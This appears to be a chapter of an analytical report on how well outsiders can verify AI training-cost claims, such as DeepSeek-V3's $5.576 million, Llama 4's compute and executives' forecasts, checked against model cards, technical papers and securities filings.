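Meta released two of the models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. The model card gives 5 million H100-hours for Scout and 2.38 million for Maverick. The total of 7.38 million hours is less than a fifth of the 39.3 million that Meta reported for Llama 3.1, and would cost about $15 million at $2 an hour.

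This comparison is unfair to Zuckerberg, because Meta produced both models by distillation from a much larger one called Behemoth, as Epoch AI points out. Meta previewed Behemoth the same day, while it was still in training. Behemoth uses 288 billion parameters per token, and Meta described a data set of more than 30 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, one pass over 30 trillion tokens takes 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 1.4 times the total for the largest Llama 3.1 model.

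Meta also disclosed that it trained Behemoth in FP8 on 32,000 GPUs, each performing 3.9 × 10^14 operations a second. At that speed, the run would have taken about 37 million chip-hours, or 48 days. The speed per GPU is 39% of an H100's peak in BF16 but only 20% of its peak in FP8, so assuming the usual 40% utilization of the FP8 peak would have underestimated the chip-hours by half.

| | Llama 3.1 | Llama 4 | Ratio |
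|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 | 5.2 × 10^25 | 1.4 |
| All three models, chip-hours | 39 million | 44 million | 1.1 |
| All three models, cost at $2 an hour | $79 million | $89 million | 1.1 |

Tenfold growth would have meant about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, or $530 million in the base case. Zuckerberg's forecast counts as a miss under the factor-of-three rule used for Amodei's forecasts. Behemoth may have trained on more than one pass of the data, or Meta may have kept training it after the preview, but reaching tenfold growth would have required seven times the disclosed amount of training.

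His ratio depends on which model he meant by "Llama 3". It was nearly right for the 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released in April 2024. Meta trained that model on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Behemoth used about eight times as much. But he spoke eight days after Meta released the much larger 405-billion-parameter model, and few listeners would have understood "Llama 3" to exclude it.

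Zuckerberg's remark about the cluster was misleading in the way the Colossus table suggests. Meta may well have had more than 100,000 H100s in one place, but its largest disclosed run used 32,000 GPUs. Even if he was right about the cluster, listeners who used its size to estimate the cost of a training run could have ended up with a figure three times too high.

### How far outsiders can check each quantity

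Physical quantities have two advantages over dollars. They don't depend on whether the company rented or bought its chips, so nobody has to choose between amortized, cloud-price and acquisition cost. Outsiders can also often check them against other evidence. The token counts, parameters and chip speeds that Meta published show that Llama 4 fell far short of a tenfold increase in computation. Meta disclosed just as much about Llama 3, but Zuckerberg's figure of "hundreds of millions of dollars" for that model still has several readings that nobody can rule out.

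A cluster is the easiest thing to check because satellites can photograph its building, and it needs chips from a supplier and a source of power. Nvidia confirmed in October 2024 that Colossus had 100,000 of its chips. An H100 accounts for about 1.7 kilowatts at full load, including Epoch AI's allowances for servers, networking and cooling, so 200,000 would need around 340 megawatts. An outsider who knew the site's power supply could reject a badly inflated chip count.

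Chip-hours and FLOP for a single run are much better evidence of its cost, but satellite images can't show which model a building is training. Outsiders can verify those numbers only when a developer publishes the model's architecture and the amount of training data, as Meta did. Anthropic's 10^26 statement is more precise than most executives' dollar figures because it has a defined unit, an upper limit and a stated treatment of reinforcement learning. But outsiders can't verify it, since Anthropic published neither the architecture nor the amount of data for the models it covers.

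The statement still deserves considerable weight as evidence about the models it covers. Kaplan and McCandlish can see Anthropic's records, the training runs had finished, and many employees would know if the limit were false. It is weaker evidence about any single Claude model, because readers can't tell from it whether that model is an exception.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular public figures on how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators the same kind of access to systems and data that its own risk assessors have. If it does, the evaluators could check each model's usage records against the 10^26 limit. The records would also show how much compute went into the experiments around each run.

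## Low cost figures and the disputes over them

The most disputed training cost came with a clear statement of what it covered. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023, released its V3 model in December 2024 and put the cost of training it at $5.576 million. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Investors sold technology shares, and many people heard the figure without ever having seen the paper it came from.

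### The DeepSeek-V3 figure

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) splits the training cost into three stages. DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, and the report assumes a rent of $2 an hour per GPU.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
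| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

This figure is the cost of the final training run, including post-training, at cloud prices. The researchers wrote that it excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, a developer removes or changes one part of a system to see how much it matters.

The figure also leaves out a cost that the researchers did not list. During post-training, they distilled reasoning ability into V3 from an R1-series model, and the 5,000 chip-hours don't include training that model. If that training cost about as much as the R1 work that DeepSeek later priced, including it would raise the total by about 5%.

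The reported chip-hours are plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Over the reported chip-hours, each chip would have averaged 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second, slightly fewer than the 3.9 × 10^14 that Meta disclosed for Behemoth. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately calculates about 2.5 million GPU-hours, 10% below the reported total.

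Amodei points out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that outsiders can download V3 and confirm its size, but can't confirm how many tokens DeepSeek trained it on. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens at the same speed, the training run would have cost about $11 million.

The hourly price matters less. At Epoch AI's range of $1.50 to $3 an hour, the run cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that one cloud provider charged $2.49 an hour for an H100 in April 2026, and at that price the run would cost $6.9 million. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics fairly called the rental figure imprecise because DeepSeek did not rent the servers, but that doesn't make the figure too low. If the chips cost $30,000 each, including their share of the cluster, and were a year old, the amortized cost was about $2.5 million.

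### How the limit dropped out

Writers soon applied the figure to things it did not measure. Entrepreneur India's *India is an incredibly important market for AI in general* described R1 as "developed for under USD 6 million", which attributed the cost to the wrong model and treated the cost of a final training run as the cost of all development. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) attributed the figure to the right model, but called it one-fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. By that ratio, a comparable model would cost $280 million.

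Comparing the two models on the same measure, GPU-hours, shows that DeepSeek's advantage over Meta was large but far less than fiftyfold. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours and performed about as well as V3 or worse. Llama used 11 times as many GPU-hours as V3, on chips of the same speed.

### The $294,000 for R1

DeepSeek did not price R1 until September 2025, when Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published a peer-reviewed account in Nature. The updated version of their earlier paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), has the same breakdown, again at $2 per H800-hour:

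- R1-Zero, a first model trained by reinforcement learning alone, took 101,000 hours and cost $202,000.
- Creating data for fine-tuning took 5,000 hours and cost $10,000.
- R1 itself took 41,000 hours and cost $82,000.

More than two-thirds of the "cost of R1" therefore went to R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released as a separate model. But the sum leaves out V3, the base model for both. Adding V3's pre-training and context extension brings the total to about $5.9 million. The researchers also mention preparatory experiments on older A100 chips with a 30-billion-parameter model, but give no cost for them.

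News coverage dropped the context of this figure even faster than that of the first. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model, but its subheading puts the cost of making the model at $300,000. A Reuters story carried by CTV News left out the base model's cost and quoted the $294,000 alongside Altman's remark that training had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. By those figures, OpenAI spent at least 340 times as much as DeepSeek. Including the base model lowers the ratio to 17, but this still compares the cost of DeepSeek's final run with what was probably a development cost for OpenAI.

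### What the critics disputed

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100, H800 and H20. They estimated that its servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million. They called the $6 million headline "wrong" and likened it to passing off one item on a bill of materials as the cost of the whole product.

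Patel and colleagues estimated all the hardware that DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer, including chips used for trading and for serving customers, rather than the computing used to train V3. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 are about 4% of that total. Patel and colleagues offered no evidence against the figure of 2.788 million GPU hours.

They were more suspicious about R1. In January 2025 they argued that DeepSeek had not disclosed how much computation R1 took because the figure would reveal more chips than the company's account suggested. The figure DeepSeek eventually published was small, and the work used 512 chips. That counts against their suspicion, though not decisively, because DeepSeek did not give a cost for the earlier experiments.

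Some coverage of the SemiAnalysis estimate made the opposite of the original mistake. Deccan Herald gave the server spending as $1.3 billion instead of $1.6 billion, and its headline presented that figure as the cost of training DeepSeek.

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told Bloomberg Television in February 2025 that DeepSeek's cost claim was "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*). He said DeepSeek seemed to have reported only the final training round, "a fraction of the total cost". DeepSeek had said the same in its own paper. Bank of America also called the figure "misleading" for leaving out research, experiments, architectures, algorithms and data (PYMNTS, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). These omissions closely match the exclusions DeepSeek stated.

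Hassabis also said that DeepSeek seemed to have distilled from Western models, but gave no details. If so, DeepSeek benefited from training that somebody else had paid for. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the base model's web data would have contained some AI-generated text. Hassabis added that Gemini performed better for its cost than DeepSeek, but he gave no figure, so nobody can check the comparison.

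US officials came closest to challenging an input to DeepSeek's cost figure. They told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of H100s despite export controls, while Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Which chips DeepSeek used matters for export policy but has little effect on the cost figure. The two chips compute at the same speed, and the H800 differs mainly in its slower connections to other chips. At $2 an hour, the same number of H100-hours would cost the same.

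| Critic | What they set against $5.6 million | Did they dispute the $5.6 million itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | All of DeepSeek's servers, $1.6 billion | No evidence against the hours |
| Hassabis | The total cost, with no sum | No |
| Bank of America | Research and development, with no sum | No |
| US officials | A different kind of chip | Only indirectly |
| Amodei | The training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No, but he noted that outsiders can't verify the token count |

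### Two Claude models at tens of millions

Amodei's reply is the most useful because he compared V3 with one of his own company's models. In his January 2025 essay, he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "cost a few $10M's to train". Nine months earlier, he had said that models then in training would cost close to $1 billion. He declined to give a more exact figure for Sonnet, but he ruled out one hidden cost by saying that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training.

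He accepted DeepSeek's $6 million figure but disputed the comparison with the billions spent by American companies, arguing that a single American model of that class had not cost billions either. He estimated that 50,000 Hopper chips had cost about $1 billion and concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American labs. In a footnote, he corrected his earlier statements that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, since the reports described a mix of three chips. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, DeepSeek's chief executive had told an interviewer, "Money has never been the problem for us".

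Amodei then argued that V3 was no cheaper than expected from the trend in training costs. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote the essay, so an equally good model should by then cost three to four times less. He judged V3 worse than Sonnet by an amount worth about another factor of two in cost, so a cost about eight times lower than Sonnet's would be normal.

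Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that", so he presumably knew that Sonnet had cost less than about $45 million, which is eight times V3's cost. If Sonnet had cost $30 million, for example, it would have cost 5.4 times as much as V3. But the factor of two for quality is Amodei's own judgement, and without it V3 would be ahead of the trend if Sonnet had cost $30 million.

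The Sonnet figure is less well defined than DeepSeek's. Amodei separates the cost of training a model from the cost of research, which suggests he means the final training run. But he doesn't say whether the figure is based on rent or depreciation, or whether it includes post-training. At $2 an hour, $20 million to $45 million would buy 10 million to 22.5 million chip-hours. Nobody outside Anthropic can test that range, because the company hasn't published the model's size or its training data.

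A similar figure for the next Sonnet came from a correction. In February 2025 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 on his blog, One Useful Thing, as part of a new generation of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Mollick added a note and reclassified Claude.

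The two parts of the correction are consistent, since 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $140 million under ordinary assumptions, but both came from Anthropic, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. According to TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s latest flagship AI might not have been incredibly costly to train*, the message came from the company's press office. TechCrunch had received no reply to its own request for confirmation when it published. Later articles and blog posts that repeat the figure all trace back to Mollick's note.

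Such a sum would buy 2 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so Mollick's threshold was at least 2.5 times too high for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is another case of an outsider overestimating Anthropic's training compute. It is unclear whether the model reused its predecessor's pre-training and, if so, whether the cost figure includes it.

### Altman's $10 million

At an Economic Times event in Delhi in June 2023, Rajan Anandan, a former Google vice-president for the region, asked Altman how an Indian team could build something substantial in AI. Altman answered that "it's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models" (NDTV, 2023).

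NDTV's version of the question doesn't mention money, but Analytics Drift quotes Anandan asking about three engineers with "not 100, but USD 10 million each". According to SightsIn Plus, when Indian executives took up the challenge, Altman protested on Twitter that the question had been about competing with OpenAI on $10 million, "which I really do think is not going to work". He added that he had still told people to try.

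He was therefore talking about a team's whole budget, and he never said that a final training run must cost more than $10 million. Many people still took DeepSeek as proof that he was wrong. The table compares V3's cost with $10 million under each definition.

| Quantity | DeepSeek-V3 | Under $10 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost of the final run | About $2.5 million | Yes |
| Cloud-price cost of the final run | $5.6 million | Yes |
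| Development cost | About $22 million | Probably not |
| Yearly research compute | $25 million to $175 million | No |
| Acquisition cost of the 2,048 chips | About $61 million | No |

The last three rows are rough estimates. For development, the median factor of 2.2 from Cottier and colleagues gives $12 million of computing. SemiAnalysis put DeepSeek's staff at about 150. A fifth of their time for a year adds $10 million at the $330,000 median pay that Cottier and colleagues assumed. Pay in China may be lower, but the computing alone would probably exceed Altman's limit.

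The low end of the research range assumes that final training runs made up the same share of R&D spending at DeepSeek as Denain and Wu estimated for MiniMax, and that V3 was DeepSeek's only final run that year. The high end is what it would cost to rent 10,000 H800s, the number SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek, assuming research used all of them all year.

So Altman's claim is right if $10 million has to pay for everything, but wrong if it has to pay only for the final training run. Anandan's wording complicates this slightly, because three engineers with $10 million each would have $30 million. That might just have covered V3's development on rented chips if they had already known how to do it.

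DeepSeek trained V3 about 18 months after the Delhi event. If costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, the same run would have cost about eight times as much in mid-2023, or $45 million. V3 therefore doesn't refute what Altman said about competing with OpenAI at the time, even by the narrowest definition, though it does show that such claims go out of date quickly.

Altman returned to the subject in Delhi in February 2025, soon after R1's release. Storyboard18 reported that he said his words had "maybe" been taken out of context and that staying at the frontier of pre-trained models was still expensive. He said small reasoning models were also expensive to train, "but it's doable". He didn't name a new minimum cost, so this version of his claim can't be tested against any particular figure.

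### Kimi K2 Thinking and other low figures

The next widely repeated low figure had no published calculation to support it. On 6 November 2025 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model with a trillion parameters. CNBC, as quoted by Willison, cited an unnamed source who said the model cost $4.6 million to train.

Five days later Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, answered questions on Reddit. According to Lv (2025), in *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*, he said that the sum was "not an official number" and that the cost was hard to quantify because much of it went on research and experiments. Zhang (2025) words his answer differently, listing failed experiments among the costs that a single figure can't capture.

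Yang neither denied the figure nor offered another. It could be right for a final run. At $2 an hour it would buy 2.3 million chip-hours, about 18% fewer than V3 took, and Moonshot said it trained on H800s, the same chips used for V3. But the figure could equally cover only the reasoning stage, or come from someone who multiplied a guessed number of chip-hours by a rental price. The United Nations University nevertheless published an article that used the $4.6 million figure to argue that expensive computing no longer protected the leading companies from competition.

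No company seems to have made a comparable claim about a 2026 model. Anthropic's 10^26 FLOP limit for most of its 2026 models is the nearest equivalent, but it is far above these figures. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, collects several disclosures about earlier models:

- OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss took 2.1 million H100-hours, with no price attached. At $2 an hour that is $4.2 million, less than V3.
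- The reinforcement learning stage of MiniMax-M1 took 512 H800s three weeks and cost $530,000. The figure leaves out the base model and a further 7.5 trillion tokens of pre-training.
- Apertus-70B took about 6 million H200-hours, or $12 million at $2 an hour, although an H200 may rent for more.

An American company has therefore disclosed a cheaper final run than DeepSeek's. A figure in chip-hours is also harder to put in a headline than one in dollars.

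### A narrow figure against a broad one

DeepSeek's $5.576 million is better evidence of the cost of a final training run than Altman's "more than $100 million" is of any cost. DeepSeek published the GPU hours, the rental price per hour, the model's size and the amount of data, so an error in one would probably be inconsistent with the others. Readers can also recalculate the total using a different rental price. Outsiders cannot recalculate Altman's figure, and he could defend it by adopting a broader definition of cost.

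A low figure is especially weak evidence when it doesn't state which costs it includes, because anyone can lower a cost by counting less. Counting only the last stage of DeepSeek's R1, for example, gives $82,000. The $4.6 million figure for Kimi K2 Thinking doesn't state what it covers and has no named source, so it deserves less weight than Amodei's "few $10M's", which is vague but attributable.

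A cost figure with a stated scope still doesn't suit every question. A government deciding whether a national laboratory could match DeepSeek would learn more from SemiAnalysis's rough estimate of DeepSeek's hardware than from the exact cost of one run. DeepSeek's figure covers the last two months of computing, when a skilled team already had the chips and knew what to train.

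## Company accounts, stock-market filings and sworn testimony

Company accounts and stock-market filings include the broad spending totals that DeepSeek's paper left out, because investors care about everything a company spends. They break spending down by category and period, not by model, so they are a poor source for the cost of a single training run. They are still useful for setting an upper limit, since a company can't have spent more on one run than on all its computing.

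### Liability for a false figure

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. The chief executive must sign it. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the statement contained an important falsehood when it took effect, or left out something readers needed to know. They don't have to prove anybody lied. The company has almost no defence, but its directors, the banks that sell the shares and the executives who signed can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. A wilful falsehood in the statement is also a crime.

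An interview carries much less legal risk. The general ban on securities fraud can cover a spoken remark, but an investor has to show that the speaker knew the remark was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the investor relied on it. A guess on a podcast about what models in general will cost would almost never meet that test.

US law is stricter about forecasts in a company's first share sale than afterwards. Since 1995 a "safe harbor" has protected listed companies that attach meaningful warnings to forward-looking statements. Congress excluded initial public offerings, so a company going public can't rely on that protection in its S-1. Judges may still dismiss a claim over a forecast that came with specific warnings, but this defense is less certain. Companies therefore have good reason to keep forecasts out of a first prospectus, which is unlikely to include an update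 to Amodei's forecast of $10 billion models.

Audits add a second check, because an independent accountant tests the annual accounts against contracts and payments. But SEC rules don't require audits of part-year figures, which include most of the Anthropic figures below. Section 11 liability still applies to those figures.

The SEC doesn't vouch for the numbers either. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus" and warns that the document is incomplete and may change. The statement had still not taken effect when Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November, so nobody could yet have sued over it under Section 11.

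Sworn testimony is more reliable than an interview but less reliable than a filing. A witness who knowingly lies commits perjury, and opposing lawyers can ask exactly which costs a figure includes, which interviewers seldom do. But witnesses often answer from memory, nobody audits their answers, and an honest mistake carries no penalty. Two of the most quoted speakers on training costs were on opposite sides of *Musk v. OpenAI*, the 2026 case over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. A cost figure from the case record would deserve more weight than the same figure from a podcast, if the question made clear what it covered.

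### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.286 billion of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The first amendment to the filing added the third quarter. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor profile of the company, gives the expense for that quarter as $9.863 billion, more than in the previous six months. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that this was 58% of the quarter's revenue. Sacra's ratios also imply that Anthropic spent about $3.4 billion in the first quarter and $5.6 billion in the second.

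According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the S-1 splits the half-year's bill between research and customers. Most of the money went to research and development, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. If all the rest was research, Anthropic's research compute for the half-year cost about $6 billion or a little more, though it could be somewhat less if part of the infrastructure served neither purpose.

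Sacra's profile covers the filing's numbers in detail, including the revenue Anthropic gave up by cutting its prices, but gives no cost for any single Claude model.

Anthropic had already published a breakdown of its research computing in September 2026. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". The figures cover the week of 13 to 20 July. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of the company's AI research compute, and research driven by AI systems about 12%.

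That week falls in the third quarter, outside the half-year, so the percentages can't be applied to the $8.945 billion. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost an average of $750 million a week in that quarter. If research took two-thirds of that, as it roughly did in the first half, it cost $500 million a week, including about $30 million for safety work and about $60 million for AI-driven research. One week's spending on research computing would then have covered a run the size of Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates cost $490 million. Neither percentage shows how much went to final runs and how much to experiments.

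The filing also helps check older press figures. Epoch AI based its 2025 estimate for Anthropic on reports in The Information. It treated the reported $4.1 billion of training spending as research compute, and used a reported gross margin of 40% to calculate that serving customers cost another $2.7 billion. The reports also projected revenue of $4.5 billion for the year, about 2% below the $4.585 billion that Sacra gives as the actual figure.

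The compute estimate is harder to check because Sacra gives the 2025 expense only for the first nine months, $4.381 billion. If the total for the year was $6.8 billion, the last quarter cost about $2.4 billion, which fits between the average of $1.5 billion for the earlier quarters and the $3.4 billion for the following quarter. The press figures for the total therefore look sound, but this doesn't show whether Epoch AI divided the total correctly between research and customers.

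### A ceiling on the final run

A final training run is part of research compute, so it can't have cost more than the company spent on research compute in the same period. When research's share of compute spending is uncertain, the company's total compute bill gives a looser upper limit that is harder to dispute.

The table applies this test to Anthropic. The 2023 total comes from You. The two-thirds research share comes from the first half of 2026 and is an assumption for the other periods.

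| Period | Compute and infrastructure | Research at two-thirds | A $1 billion run | A $10 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.4 billion | $0.3 billion | More than the whole bill | More than the whole bill |
| January to September 2025 | $4.4 billion | $2.9 billion | 34% of research | More than the whole bill |
| First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | $6.0 billion | 17% of research | More than the whole bill |
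| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | $6.6 billion | 15% of research | More than the whole bill |
| January to September 2026 | $18.8 billion | $12.5 billion | 8% of research | 80% of research |

Anthropic can't have charged a $10 billion training run to the first half of 2026, because its total compute bill for research and customers was smaller than that. A run spread from April to September is barely more plausible, since it would have taken 97% of the research compute and left almost nothing for experiments or the other models Anthropic released this year.

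A $1 billion run passes this test easily, but so would many false claims. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs at other companies took between 9.6% (OpenAI) and 22.6% (MiniMax) of R&D compute. Those estimates give a tighter but less certain limit. If Anthropic's share was in that range, all its final runs in the first half of 2026 together cost between $570 million and $1.3 billion. A single $1 billion run would have taken most of that amount or exceeded it. Such a run is possible, but Anthropic would have had to put an unusually large share of its computing into one model.

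The test is useless for checking a low figure. A run at the 10^26 FLOP limit that Anthropic's co-founders gave for most of their 2026 models would cost about $140 million, or 2% of the half-year's spending on research compute. If the true cost were five times as high, it would still be well below the ceiling.

The test doesn't rule out a $10 billion run next year either. Sacra reports that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026. If nearly all of that pays for computing and two-thirds goes to research, the ceiling rises to about $47 billion. Final runs would then cost $4.5 billion at OpenAI's 2024 proportion and $10.5 billion at MiniMax's. Anthropic could pay for a $10 billion run, but even at MiniMax's proportion it would take nearly the entire budget for final runs.

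### Where the test can go wrong

A claimed training cost and the ceiling set by a company's reported expenses have to measure the same thing. A company that rents its chips records the rent as an expense, while one that owns them records depreciation, which is often about half as much for the same chip-hours. A run worth $1 billion at cloud prices might therefore add only $500 million to an owner's expenses, and someone who compared the two figures directly could reject a true claim.

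The purchase of a cluster is even easier to misjudge, because companies spread the expense over several years in their accounts. If an executive says that a model "cost $10 billion" and means the cluster, the claim can be true even if the company reports a yearly compute expense of $9 billion.

Changes in compute prices also move the ceiling, even when the amount of computation stays the same. Anthropic's profit margin fell in the third quarter of 2026, and Sacra reports that the company attributed this mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute, about half the quarter's compute bill, that cost more than usual. Spending on research compute can therefore grow faster than the amount of computing available for training.

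The line between computing for research and computing for customers is less clear than the split suggests. During reinforcement learning a model produces large numbers of answers, which is the same kind of computing as answering customers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal for checking how AI companies use their chips, count this work as "internal inference", along with evaluations and the company's own coding agents. A company that used those categories could report much of a model's post-training separately from its pre-training. Dean and Larsen also have a separate category for idle chips, such as spares and racks not yet in use, which make up 7% of the total in their hypothetical example. Idle chips add to a company's compute bill even though they aren't used for training.

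The net loss is the figure most likely to appear in a headline, and the worst one to use as a ceiling on training costs. Anthropic's net loss was $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing instruments, which have nothing to do with training. Its operating loss was $1.26 billion, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

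### Amodei's remarks against the filing

Anthropic's spending totals can settle a few questions Amodei's interviews left open. In April 2024 he said models costing close to $1 billion were already in training, but did not say whose they were. You puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at $433 million for 2023 and its growth since then at about fourfold a year, which implies roughly $1.7 billion for 2024. The same growth rate gives $6.9 billion for 2025, close to the $6.8 billion in press reports, so the 2024 estimate is probably not far off.

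A $1 billion run would have taken almost 60% of Anthropic's total computing spending in 2024, which includes the cost of serving customers. Anthropic could have started such a run and paid for part of it in 2025, but Amodei was more likely describing his competitors.

Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure spending for 2023 is consistent with the smaller figure that Patel suggested to Amodei in August of that year, $100 million for Claude 2. That would have been 23% of the total, a large share for one model, though Anthropic had far fewer customers then.

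In June 2026 he made two remarks to Bloomberg, one about threefold or fourfold growth in compute and the other about tenfold growth. In the first nine months of 2026 the company spent 4.3 times as much on compute and infrastructure as in the same months of 2025, and its revenue was 13 times as high. The first remark is close to the growth in compute spending, and the second is much closer to the growth in revenue, which suggests that he misspoke. This is not proof, because spending and computing power can grow at different rates and a plan can differ from the outcome.

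### MiniMax and Zhipu

MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Hong Kong law, much like US law, makes directors liable for untrue statements in a prospectus. Both companies' prospectuses report the cost of computing for model development separately, so outsiders don't have to guess its share of total computing spending.

Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) reproduces Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at MiniMax and Zhipu. MiniMax's figures cover January to September 2025, and Zhipu's cover January to June. Zhipu spent 58% of its total on R&D compute. About 12.3% of that compute went to final training runs, so those runs made up about 7% of the company's total spending.

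MiniMax and Zhipu are useful mainly because they show how loose the ceiling is. Denain and Wu estimate that it was 4.4 times the cost of the final training runs at MiniMax and 8.1 times at Zhipu, so a Zhipu executive could have overstated the cost of every final run eightfold without exceeding it.

The ratios also have errors. The prospectuses give only the R&D compute, so the cost of the final runs depends on outside estimates of compute and rental prices. The periods are also short. If Zhipu began training a model in late 2024 and released it in early 2025, the half-year's accounts leave out part of its cost. Both companies are also much smaller than Anthropic, and a small company may have to use a larger share of its computing for final runs because it can't afford as many experiments.

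### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX's 2026 prospectus, which covers xAI, discloses that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. An earlier draft, which the research firm PitchBook reviewed, also gave a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at Colossus II, but SpaceX later deleted that figure.

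The deleted $2.7 million figure almost certainly leaves out the chips. At 1.7 kilowatts per H100, one megawatt supplies about 590 chips, which would cost $17.6 million at $30,000 each. Colossus II uses newer chips with different prices and power needs, but those differences can't explain a gap of more than sixfold. Morningstar concludes that SpaceX could earn back its investment in AI infrastructure in under a month. If the $2.7 million covers only buildings, power and cooling, earning back the investment with chips included would probably take closer to half a year.

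The figure is also weaker evidence because SpaceX removed it. Investors can sue over what a registration statement contains when it takes effect, which does not include a line deleted from an earlier draft. SpaceX may have found an error, or it may have wanted to keep its building costs from rivals.

The contract is much better evidence, and it changes how to read Musk's chip counts. Chips that SpaceX rents to Anthropic can't train Grok at the same time, so an estimate of a Grok model's cost based on the size of SpaceX's clusters would wrongly include them. A ceiling on xAI's training costs would start with the AI business's computing expense, including depreciation on its own chips, and subtract the part that serves outside customers.

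The contract also gives a sense of scale for claims about Grok. A $1 billion run would cost as much as Anthropic pays SpaceX in 24 days, and a $10 billion run as much as it pays in eight months. A company with this much computing to spare could easily afford a $1 billion run, but a $10 billion run would mean forgoing a great deal of income. These comparisons don't cap what a run could cost, because the rent is for computing that xAI has given up.

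Payments under the contract are easier to check than most figures because two companies have to account for them. At the full monthly rate, Anthropic would owe $3.75 billion a quarter, or 38% of its compute and infrastructure expense in the third quarter of 2026. If one company's filing contained a large error, the two filings should therefore disagree.

### OpenAI's spending in press reports

Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's compute spending comes from journalists who saw its documents. Based on such reports, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2024 spending on R&D compute at about $5 billion, with only a tenth going to the final training runs of released models and the rest to experiments, basic research and unreleased models.

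If the reports are accurate, OpenAI therefore could not have spent $10 billion on a training run in 2024. A $1 billion run would have been under the ceiling, but it would have cost twice Epoch AI's estimate for all of OpenAI's final runs that year combined.

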